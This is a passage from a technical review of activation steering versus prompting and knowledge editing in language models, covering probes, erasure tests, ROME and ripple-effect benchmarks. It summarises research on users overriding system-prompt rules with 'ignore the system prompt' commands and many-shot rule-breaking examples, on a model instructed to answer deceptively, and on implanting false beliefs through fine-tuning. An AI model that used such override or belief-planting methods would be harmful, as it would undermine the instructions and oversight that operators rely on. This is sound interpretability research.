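Steering works better than prompting when a user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules about what a response must not contain. They enforced each rule with either a system prompt (a standing instruction included in every conversation) or a RePS vector, then had users tell the model to ignore the system prompt. On a scale from 0 to 2, the vector scored 0.870 on Gemma 3 12B, while the best prompt scored 0.427. On the 27B model, the vector scored 0.734 and the best prompt 0.275. The prompts did worse on the larger model, probably because it is better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

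The vector's advantage depends on the attack. When users instead filled the prompt with many examples of rule-breaking answers, placing the system prompt after the user's message worked about as well as the vector. Without any attack, prompting kept a concept out of the answers better than steering did.

A very short intervention can also be enough. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added a vector at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few, and let the model continue on its own. They call this prefix steering. In one example, the prompt asked for instructions to make a dangerous drug. When steered at a single token, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering.

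The idea came from comparing the two routes inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that lets one token draw information from others. A head's output is a weighted average:

o = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + ...) / (a₁ + a₂ + ...)

Here v is the information a token carries and a is the weight the head gives it. Adding a prompt token p adds a term to the top and bottom. Changing an existing token n can have the same effect if its new weight is aₙ + aₚ and its new information is (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ). Suppose n has weight 1 and information 0, while p has weight 3 and information 4. Giving n a weight of 4 and information of 3 produces the same sums as adding p.

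Zhu and Zhu proved that a suitable steering vector exists under certain conditions. The proof covers one attention head at one moment, with everything else held fixed, so it doesn't show that a vector can replace a whole prompt. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the match tended to get worse as the prompt got longer.

Zhu and Zhu compared prefix steering, ordinary steering and prompting on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a math problem in a box. Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and writing the final answer in plain text. The two formatting tasks are almost identical, but math-trained models tend to box their answers anyway. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering did better on plain text because the prompt has to overcome this tendency.

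The same formatting choice favored prompting in one direction and steering in the other, so that result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that steering works for moods and prompting works for formats. The model's default behavior also seems to matter, at least for this pair of tasks.

### How much of the gap is poor technique?

For topics and personality traits, most of the gap between prompting and steering seems to come from poor steering technique. When researchers improved the vectors for the same behaviors, steering scores rose from far below prompting to about level with it. Prefix steering used ordinary difference-in-means directions, so changing when steering is applied can help without a new way to find the vector.

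Poor technique explains less of steering's failure on exact words, because RePS also fell well short there. It doesn't explain the failure on rules that need a number, because a single fixed vector can't express different numbers. Researchers could train a separate vector for each number, but with a prompt they only need to change one word.

The prompts could also have been better. Bas and Novak used one short template, and AxBench used one machine-written instruction per concept. On SteerEval, adding three examples raised Llama's level 3 average from 2.72 to 3.21. Comparing a carefully trained vector with an unrefined prompt can understate what prompting can do, just as the early comparisons understated steering.

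Researchers may be able to use prompting and steering together. On every model, adding steering to the prompt raised the success rate on the format rules above that of prompting alone. Gemma 2 2B, for example, followed 66.8% of the rules with prompting alone and 83.2% with a single-layer steering vector added, though its text was slightly less coherent.

### Sorting behaviors by what works

| Behavior | Prompting | Steering | How good is the evidence? |
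|---|---|---|---|
| Broad personality traits | Works well | Works about as well, even with simple vectors | Fair: two studies that agree, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Broad sentiment | Works well | Close to prompting | Fair: two studies, though one favors prompting |
| Harmful traits such as sycophancy | Works well | Trained vectors match it; simple ones do so only with a large loss of coherence | Fair: three traits on three models, plus one broader study |
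| Mentioning a topic | Works well | Simple vectors do badly; the best trained ones match prompting | Good on the number of concepts, but mostly from Gemma models |
| Using an exact word | Works well | Simple vectors fail; RePS partly works | Thin: one study with 24 such goals |
| Following a format rule | Usually works | Works if the strength varies by token; struggles with rules that need a number | Fair: 12 rule types on four models |
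| Playing a familiar role or public figure | Works well | Much worse | Thin: one study, one model, one layer |
| Refusing harmful requests | Works less well | Works better | Thin as a comparison: one study on four models |
| Keeping a rule that the user attacks | Often fails | Holds up better against direct commands to ignore it | Thin: one study with 20 rules |

Imitating public figures shows one of the widest gaps between prompting and steering, but the evidence for it is some of the weakest. The vector for each figure was made with a single simple method. That method also did badly on harmful traits, and Heyman and Vandeputte got better results by replacing it. Training a vector whose strength varies by token to imitate a successful Marie Curie prompt would directly test Bas and Novak's explanation. If the trained vector still reproduced her tone but not her knowledge, the limit would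 look much more like a property of the behavior than a fault in the method.

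## If a probe can read a behavior, can that behavior be controlled?

In AxBench, difference-in-means directions detected concepts well but steered toward them poorly. Galeone and colleagues examined this gap between detection and control by comparing two behaviors of Gemma 2 2B. A single direction both detected and controlled JSON formatting. For questions about invented entities, detection was perfect but did not lead to control.

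### JSON formatting and invented entities

Gemma wrapped its JSON in code markers every time unless the prompt told it not to. The team built a direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. They subtracted the row for the code marker from the row for the brace that opens unwrapped JSON. On 32 simple arithmetic questions, this direction separated the activations that led to unwrapped JSON from those that led to wrapped JSON.

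Adding the same direction at layers 20 to 25 controlled the format. The model always used the markers at coefficients below 2.5 and never above 3.5, and its answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions of the same length removed the markers, and neither did any of 10 directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens.

For the other behavior, the team asked 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities. Its activations separated the two groups perfectly. They also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones with an AUC of 0.993, so they probably reflect how familiar an entity is, not just how odd its name looks.

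The team tried three directions:

| Direction | How the team built it | Detection of invented entities | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average activations for one group of questions minus those for the other | AUC 1.000 | More fabrication |
| Cautious wording | Output rows for words like "Unfortunately" minus rows for words like "Paris" | AUC near 1 | Fabrication fell from about 70% to 40% |
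| Refusal | Output rows for words like "cannot" minus rows for words like "Yes" | AUC about 0.7 | Refusals rose from 60% to 80% on a set of 20 questions |

The refusal result comes from only the part of that direction at right angles to the cautious-wording direction. The paper doesn't report results for subtracting the difference in means instead of adding it, which might have increased refusals. Two other good detectors also failed to control refusals. Amplifying one sparse autoencoder feature up to 50 times didn't change the refusals, and switching off the 500 neurons that best separated the groups had no effect either.

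The cautious-wording direction and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of 0.12, which is an angle of about 83 degrees. The team combined the two by rotating the cautious-wording direction 15 degrees toward refusal:

v = 0.97·(cautious wording) + 0.26·(the part of refusal at right angles to it)

On a harder set of questions, adding this vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. It caused only one false refusal on 55 questions about real entities.

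The repair was partial, and the evidence that the rotation caused it is weak. The harder test compared the rotated vector only with no steering. In a comparison of rotation angles on 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of the questions with the unrotated vector and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

### Why the angle doesn't predict control

The 83-degree angle between detection and refusal may not explain why control failed, since the cautious-wording direction still cut fabrication by almost half. Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle could predict how well a behavior responds to steering and concluded that it could not.

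The angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that controls it depends on which detector the researchers choose. For JSON formatting, the two directions look aligned only because the team used one vector for both jobs. When they built a separate detector from activations, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that controlled the format. Many directions can also detect the same thing. The difference in means and the cautious-wording direction both detected invented entities almost perfectly, yet they were about 83 degrees apart.

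Models with similar angles also behaved differently. The cosine similarity was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, but Gemma 2 2B usually fabricated answers while Llama 3.2 1B refused every question about an invented entity.

The small positive similarity may come from the word lists. "I" has a positive weight in both directions and "The" has a negative weight in both, while the sign for "It" differs between them. If every token's row had the same length and were at right angles to the others, these shared words alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. The team used the same lists for every model, so the overlap could also explain why the results agree across models, although the team argues that this agreement rules out an effect of word choice.

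They suggest testing instead whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it. The JSON direction did so with an AUC of about 1, but the refusal direction reached only about 0.7. The idea is worth testing, but two behaviors are too few to establish a rule.

### Hallucinations that steering never corrected

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to fix wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, using activations from just before the answer and during its start. They then built a difference-in-means vector in the probe's activation space and added it at one layer, just before the answer began. This corrected no wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths tested.

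The authors suggest that the signal might accompany hallucinations without causing them, or that the intervention might have been too simple. Their probes were also weak, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73. In five of the seven models, the probability the model gave its own answer detected errors better than the probe did. The smallest model answered only 13.2% of the questions correctly, so many of its errors probably came from missing facts that no vector could supply.

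A correction rate of exactly zero is odd, because disturbing a model usually fixes a few answers by chance. Sadeghi and Becker found that even steering in random directions fixed 6% to 9% of errors for which the model could sometimes give the right answer. Roy and colleagues report 0% even when they sampled answers at random, which should have corrected some errors without any steering. They don't report using the same code to steer another behavior, so the intervention may have been faulty.

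Getting a model to admit ignorance may be a fairer goal for steering than getting it to answer correctly. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown". The share of errors that became "I don't know" or similar rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where the model's sampled answers varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where the model consistently repeated the error. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even when the model could sometimes give it.

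When steering along a readable direction fails, at least three explanations are possible, and they predict different results in other tests:

| Explanation | What erasing the signal should do | What else could work |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the signal | Leave the behavior unchanged | Changing whatever the model does use |
| The model uses the signal, but one constant vector can't correct the behavior | Change the behavior | Several directions at once, or a change that depends on the input |
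| The researchers chose the wrong direction | Depends on whether they erase the right one | A different single vector |

### Does the model use the signal?

A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it can score well without learning much from the activations. When Nadaf trained a probe to name the usual color of an object, the right color was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on shuffled answers did at least as well, because there are so few common colors that a probe can score well just by guessing them.

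Shuffling the answers catches this kind of false success. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which researchers change the inputs that determine a property and see whether the probe still works without retraining. But a probe could pass both checks and still read something that has no effect on the model's output.

Researchers can test whether the information a probe reads affects the behavior by erasing that information and seeing whether the behavior changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) traces this test to amnesic probing, a 2021 method by Elazar and colleagues. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match the property's importance to the model's task.

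The simplest way to erase a direction v of length 1 is:

h′ = h − (h·v)·v

If v points along x in the toy model, erasing v moves an angry text from (3, 4) to (0, 4). If the model's reply is just as angry as before, the model probably wasn't relying on x at that layer. But the same information may survive in another direction, which would make a useful signal look unused. The erased direction may also carry other information, in which case the behavior changes for an unrelated reason.

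In a limited version of this test, Galeone and colleagues removed the cautious-wording direction from the last layer's activation for the Norlandia question. The model still predicted "Nor" as its next token with almost the same probability, so that direction had little direct effect on this prediction. But because other directions also separate real from invented entities, the information was probably still in the activation.

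Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they matched the direction of a truth probe from earlier work and once by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

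Removing features that scored highly in both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap was smaller when the team chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing features in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

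Some of this difference is expected, because the team picked the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. Still, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but flipped fewer answers. A probe can therefore combine information that the model uses heavily with information it barely uses. Removing the shared features also didn't make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

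Liu also tried erasure on the medical errors that Llama 3.1 8B made after long reasoning, removing the difference in means between correct answers and these errors at layer 16. This corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 right ones wrong, so accuracy on the 1,273 questions fell by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing each of 10 random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

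The drop puts accuracy about two standard deviations below the random results, which suggests that the direction carries something the model uses. Liu notes that this could be medical reasoning that happens to share the direction with the error signal, or that the direction itself could be necessary for correct reasoning. A version that adjusted for variation within each group lowered accuracy by only 2.1 points, which could be chance. In the abstract, Liu calls the method LEACE, the name of a more thorough erasure technique, but explains in a footnote that the full technique remains untested.

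### When one constant vector isn't enough

A constant vector can't correct different inputs differently. Suppose one answer should change from "false" to "true" and another from "true" to "false". A push toward "true" can fix only the first, even if the model relies entirely on that direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that small pushes along the direction of a perfect truth detector had no consistent effect. The paper also tested a version that used the correct answer to choose the direction of each push, because the effects could otherwise cancel out.

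Liu's steering results show a similar balance of gains and losses. Steering with vectors for specific kinds of error lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. However, in three conditions that Liu examined closely, 38% to 56% of the answers changed, and the changes did more harm than good overall. Steering with the general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

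A small neural network that calculated a different change for each activation did slightly better. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This fits the idea that a constant vector was too simple, but the gain is small and Liu calls the evidence preliminary.

None of ten prompting methods reliably helped either, so these errors aren't an example of prompting succeeding where steering fails. The best method added 0.6 points. Taking the most common answer from ten attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model had much of the knowledge it needed, but no single prompt or vector reliably got the model to use it.

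Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether several directions could control a behavior better than one. They put an error into one step of a correct solution by Gemma 2 9B, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. The model either ignored the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. A probe identified which of these happened with 75.3% accuracy, 8.1 percentage points better than always guessing the most common outcome. Another probe detected whether the model followed the error, with 86.2% accuracy.

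Jia and Mu then steered the model along the direction from an error-following probe, using coefficients from −10 to 10 at layer 21. Across 11,556 steered continuations, no setting reliably changed the outcome, and the probe's direction did no better than random ones. Steering changed none of the 726 cases where the model ignored the error. Open corrections were too rare to tell whether steering affected them.

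Next, they steered with up to eight directions at once, taken from a probe that distinguished all three outcomes. At the strongest negative setting, steering with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases (24.6%) where the model had followed the error. No single direction had changed more than 5%. A different set of eight directions, built from average activations and the main ways the activations varied, worked less well.

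These results suggest that control over following an error is spread across several directions. But the 24.6% comes from so few cases that its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 37%. It was also the best result from many settings, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect. The other three quarters of the cases didn't change, and neither did most cases where the model ignored the error.

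### When the direction is wrong

The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for changing it. Suppose the first number in an activation rises with both truth and the topic of a statement, while the second depends only on the topic:

| Statement | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| False | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| True | (1, 0) | (5, 4) |

The difference in means is (1, 0). As a probe, it uses only the first number and has an AUC of 0.75, because the false statement about topic B scores higher than the true one about topic A. The direction (1, −1) gives a perfect probe because it subtracts the second number from the first, which removes the topic.

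Scaled to length 1 for use as a steering vector, that probe is (0.71, −0.71). If later layers compute truth from the first number alone, this vector is only 71% as effective as the difference in means, and it also changes the topic. If later layers subtract the second number from the first, as the probe does, this vector is the better one for steering. The probe's accuracy can't show which computation the later layers use.

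Sadeghi and Becker measured this tradeoff in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a range of directions:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·d

Here d is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A smaller λ corrects more for irrelevant variation, such as differences in topic, while a very large λ gives the difference in means. The researchers adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

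The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But they steered only 21% to 64% as well as the difference in means for truthfulness, and about equally well for sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best probes were.

This matters for *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which seems to show a very long lag during training. It tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. Probes read the target information almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward, while the models' answers improved much more slowly. Steering along the probe's direction had no significant effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, a harmful effect in four, and a helpful effect in one.

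Xun concludes that internal information becomes readable long before it affects behavior. But the study steered only along probe directions, which Sadeghi and Becker found can be much weaker for steering than the difference in means. The main measurements also used a steering vector of fixed length, even though activations along the probe's direction grew by a factor of 2 to 57 with training and model size. Xun reports that where steering had no effect, changing its strength made little difference. The probe's near-perfect reading after only 1,000 steps might also mean that it relied on something obvious in the prompts. The results are good evidence that these probe directions were poor controls, but not that the models had no usable direction.

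### Steering without a working probe

Nadaf expected to find many tasks where a model's activations contained the right answer but steering failed. That happened in only 3 of the 72 task-model pairs. In 10 others, steering worked even though the output matrix couldn't read the answer.

The vectors came from the difference between activations with and without 15 worked examples in the prompt. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the vector for naming a country's capital gave 88.0% accuracy. Without steering, the right answer was among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. The vector worked best in early layers, leaving most of the model's layers to turn its effect into an answer.

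Nadaf suggests that the vector carries an instruction, such as "name the capital", and not the answer. If so, that would help explain the mismatch, because the readout tested for "Paris" while the vector supplied the task. A probe for the task might have worked well. The vector exists only because average activations with and without the examples differ, so a probe should be able to read at least some information about that difference.

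The scoring may also exaggerate the mismatch. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, but the readout checked only the first. Even after steering, the readout found the right capital for at most 7.8% of prompts. This suggests many correct answers began with a different token than the one the readout checked for.

The five cases in which a more flexible probe also failed are somewhat stronger evidence, but that probe was trained on only about 70 words per task and tested on new ones, so it could easily have missed information that was there. For synonyms, the right answer for a new word might never have appeared in the training data.

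Tool use is a weaker example. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the difference between activations just before a model wrote a reasoning step and just before it called a tool. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector for running code cut average tool calls per math question from 1.93 to 0.35, while accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.3%. Erasing the vector's direction raised the average to 2.25 calls. Erasure increased tool use in all five models and all three kinds of task, which is good evidence that the models use these directions.

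Activations at tool-use steps formed two loose groups that aligned with the vector to different degrees. If tool use had a simple linear encoding, they would have pointed consistently away from the vector. Chen and colleagues suggest the groups formed because information about the tools comes from the prompt, not the model's weights. The vectors therefore controlled a choice even though activations didn't separate cleanly along them. A probe trained to detect that choice might still have succeeded by using a different direction.

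## Does knowledge editing show the same gap?

Knowledge editing also shows a gap between prompting and internal control. A weight edit can usually make a model repeat a new fact, but the model often fails to reason from it. The same model tends to reason from the fact much better when it is in the prompt.

Suppose researchers want a model to treat the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, as if it were in Paris. They could begin each prompt with "Imagine that the Space Needle were in Paris", or they could edit the weights so that the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". Either method can make the model name the right city. But if someone asks which language people speak around the tower, the model has to combine two facts:

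Space Needle → Paris → French

The prompt contains the word "Paris", so every layer can use it. A weight edit in one layer affects only the computation from that layer onward, and a later layer still has to link Paris to French. If the layers that link cities to languages come before the edit, the model may answer "English". The edit may also push so strongly toward its target word that the model answers "Paris".

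### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

The best-known weight edit came from an attempt to find where models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times:

1. **Clean run:** The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** They add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name, so the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
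3. **Restored run:** They repeat the corrupted run, but copy back the saved activation at one layer and token. The rest of the computation continues normally.

If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored activation carried information about the fact. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.462, the recovery would be:

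(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, contributed most. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

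They then designed an edit to test this idea, called rank-one model editing, or ROME. It applies the correction from the earlier Louvre example to a weight matrix W in one MLP:

1. Find the input k that stands for the Space Needle, by averaging the vectors that reach W at the end of the name after 50 short random texts.
2. Find an output v that makes the model predict "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the originals.
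3. Correct W as before, but with an extra term, C:

W′ = W + (v − W·k)·(C⁻¹·k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹·k)ᵀ·k)

C describes how the inputs to W vary across ordinary text, and including it reduces the edit's effect on other facts. The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

In 2022 tests of ROME edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the new answer was more likely than the old one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. These tests didn't require the model to write the answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write normally after each ROME edit, and it answered only 69.1% of the edited questions correctly.

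### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They used four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. They also varied the goal of the edit, in case tracing was more useful for some goals than others. One of their examples was the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

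| Editing problem | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the name |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise corrupts the name |

For ordinary ROME edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. Across all the methods and problems, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the layer alone. It added the most for fact forcing, which resembles tracing because both involve recovering the right answer from a corrupted name.

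The ROME result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't explain the whole finding. Across the methods and problems, the layer alone explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation, and adding tracing explained very little more.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, but not where a change would best alter the answer, which is what editing requires. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with showing the importance of the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

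Another possible reply is that many layers could store the same fact, even if only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could. If so, an edit in one layer could override what the model recalls in another. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but didn't test it. They tested simple facts in models with up to 6 billion parameters, and measured success on the edited fact and its rephrasings, not on what follows from that fact.

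A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a model stores something. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Heads chosen by probes worked much better than random ones with simple steering vectors, but random heads often worked just as well when the edits were optimized. They also tested edits to single heads chosen at random. Five of the 24 were about as effective as fine-tuning across the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. So tracing can fail to find the best place for an edit, much as a good probe can fail to find a direction that controls a behavior.

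### Testing the consequences of an edit

A fact can have many consequences, and an edit should change those without disturbing anything else. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits with six kinds of test. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example | Correct result |
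|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | Prince |
| Composition with the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Nicholas's profession now counts |
| Composition with another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas now counts |
| Subject alias | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Nicholas now counts |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling other than Nicholas? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
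| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

Cohen and colleagues compared weight edits with a prompt that began "Imagine that" and stated the new fact. They counted only edits the model could repeat, and only test questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Even so, the prompt scored more than 10 points higher than ROME, a weight-editing method, on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion parameters).

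The question about the language around the Space Needle belongs to the second kind in the table. On GPT-NeoX, the prompt scored 92.4% on such questions about popular subjects, while ROME scored 29.4%. ROME did better on facts recently added to the database behind the benchmark, scoring 54.3% to the prompt's 29.0%. In a sample of LLaMA's errors, 71% of the prompt's failures were answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% of ROME's. More of ROME's failures were wrong answers or unrelated text.

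*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar advantage for prompting on a newer model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It tested methods on the same RippleEdits subjects, checked that each edit had been applied, and scored the text the model generated. Retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored only 0.438, but this was well above ROME (0.145) and two later methods, AlphaEdit (0.168) and WISE (0.142).

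### Questions with several steps

In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested whether edited models could answer questions that required two to four facts. GPT-J answered 40.5% of them before editing, although it knew all the individual facts. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions.

Asking the model to reason step by step raised ROME's score to 19.9%. When the model writes out an intermediate answer, it can use that text in the next step. Zhong and colleagues got 38.9% with MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the new facts as text. MeLLo breaks a question into parts, drafts an answer to each, and checks it against the most relevant stored fact. Some of its advantage could come from this extra checking. Its score fell to 14.2% when it had to search the combined edits for 3,000 questions.

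In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined why ROME fails on two-step questions. They edited either the first or the second fact in the chain and told GPT-J to answer without writing out its reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Edited layers | First fact edited: that fact alone | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: that fact alone | Second fact edited: two-step question |
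|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

In the Space Needle question, the edit changes the first fact, so an early edit is better because it leaves more layers for the second step. If the edit changes the second fact, a later edit is better. Suppose an edit at layer 5 moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, and someone asks which country the world's tallest building is in. The model has to identify the building first, and by then the computation may already have passed layer 5.

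Copying the edit into six layers helped with this timing problem, but only when the second fact was the edited one. In a separate test, it also reduced the share of facts about similar subjects that survived an edit from 76.3% to 17.0% and made the model's writing much more repetitive. He and colleagues attribute this to the edited fact becoming so strong that it suppresses other information.

These failures come from small, local edits, and other changes to the weights can work better. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measured how deeply models adopt a new fact, including whether they apply it in related contexts. Simple prompting and local weight edits both failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many generated documents written as if the fact were true often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile. Prompting therefore shouldn't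 be treated as the ideal either, because a model can reason from a stated fact without adopting it firmly.

### When the edited model writes freely

Many earlier tests made it too easy for an edited model to repeat the new fact. Yang and colleagues found that six editing methods scored about 96% in the usual tests but averaged only 38.5% on Llama 2 7B when the model wrote its own answers. The methods varied widely, with ROME scoring 58.5% and GRACE 1.2%.

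One cause was teacher forcing, in which the test supplies the correct earlier tokens while checking each new one. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with "Albert", the test counts that token as wrong but then continues from "Wilhelm", so one mistake can't lead to others. The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, which hid cases where an edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it or added something false.

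For ROME on Llama 3 8B, the cutoff mattered more than teacher forcing. Without extra instructions in the prompt, removing teacher forcing only lowered the score from 98.5% to 96.7%. Under a stricter judge, letting the model continue until it stopped on its own lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Many of these edits therefore produced the right words but left the model unable to finish its answer properly.

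Results were much worse after 1,000 edits in a row, with an average success rate of 9.3%. ROME's rate was 0.1% on each of the three models tested, while a form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that existing methods still often do well with teacher forcing but much worse without it after large weight changes.

Edits made through the prompt, which Yang and colleagues didn't test, can also fail under strict scoring. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote the new answer and didn't mention the old one within 50 tokens. With 1,000 edits, the success rate of a prompting method called IKE fell from 68.8% under probability-based scoring to 0.4% under this rule. MEND, which changes weights, fell from 51.5% to 1.8%. The rule is harsh because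 it would fail a model that correctly explained that a new fact had replaced an old one. Still, the result shows that prompting's advantage depends on the method and the test.

### How closely this matches the steering gap

Editing and steering both show that a simple internal change can fall well short of a prompt, and that a more thorough method can recover some of the difference. But simple steering vectors do well at broad goals and badly at exact words, while ROME is good at producing an exact word such as "Paris" and bad at the wider changes that should follow. This is as expected from a method that chooses v to make one word likely after one kind of sentence.

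Editing is also harder than steering in some ways. An edit must replace an answer the model already has, leave similar facts unchanged and keep working after further edits. Poor results after 1,000 edits are evidence about the harm done by permanent changes, and most steering experiments don't test anything directly comparable.

There is even less evidence on how editing changes during training. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) tested edits at checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, but only those made through the prompt. A typical prompt stated that the capital of France is Rome, then began the same sentence again for the model to complete. At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 training steps, the model gave the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the training data, facts with strong associations became harder to edit. Facts with weaker associations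 became harder to edit, then somewhat easier, then harder again.

The early success may show only that the model could copy a word from the previous sentence, since the test included no questions about consequences. The result also doesn't show when weight edits start to work. Testing both kinds of edit at the same checkpoints, with questions about the fact and its consequences, would show whether editing has a lag like the one reported for anger.

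## Why can a model have a behavior but no direction that controls it?

A prompt only has to trigger the computation that produces a behavior, however complicated that computation is. A steering vector works only if the behavior also depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Training may not have produced such a direction yet. The direction that separates the examples may not produce the right output. Or the behavior may need changes that differ from one input or token to the next, which no single vector can supply. Each explanation has some experimental support, but they have different implications for whether more training would make steering work.

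### Facts first, a truth direction later

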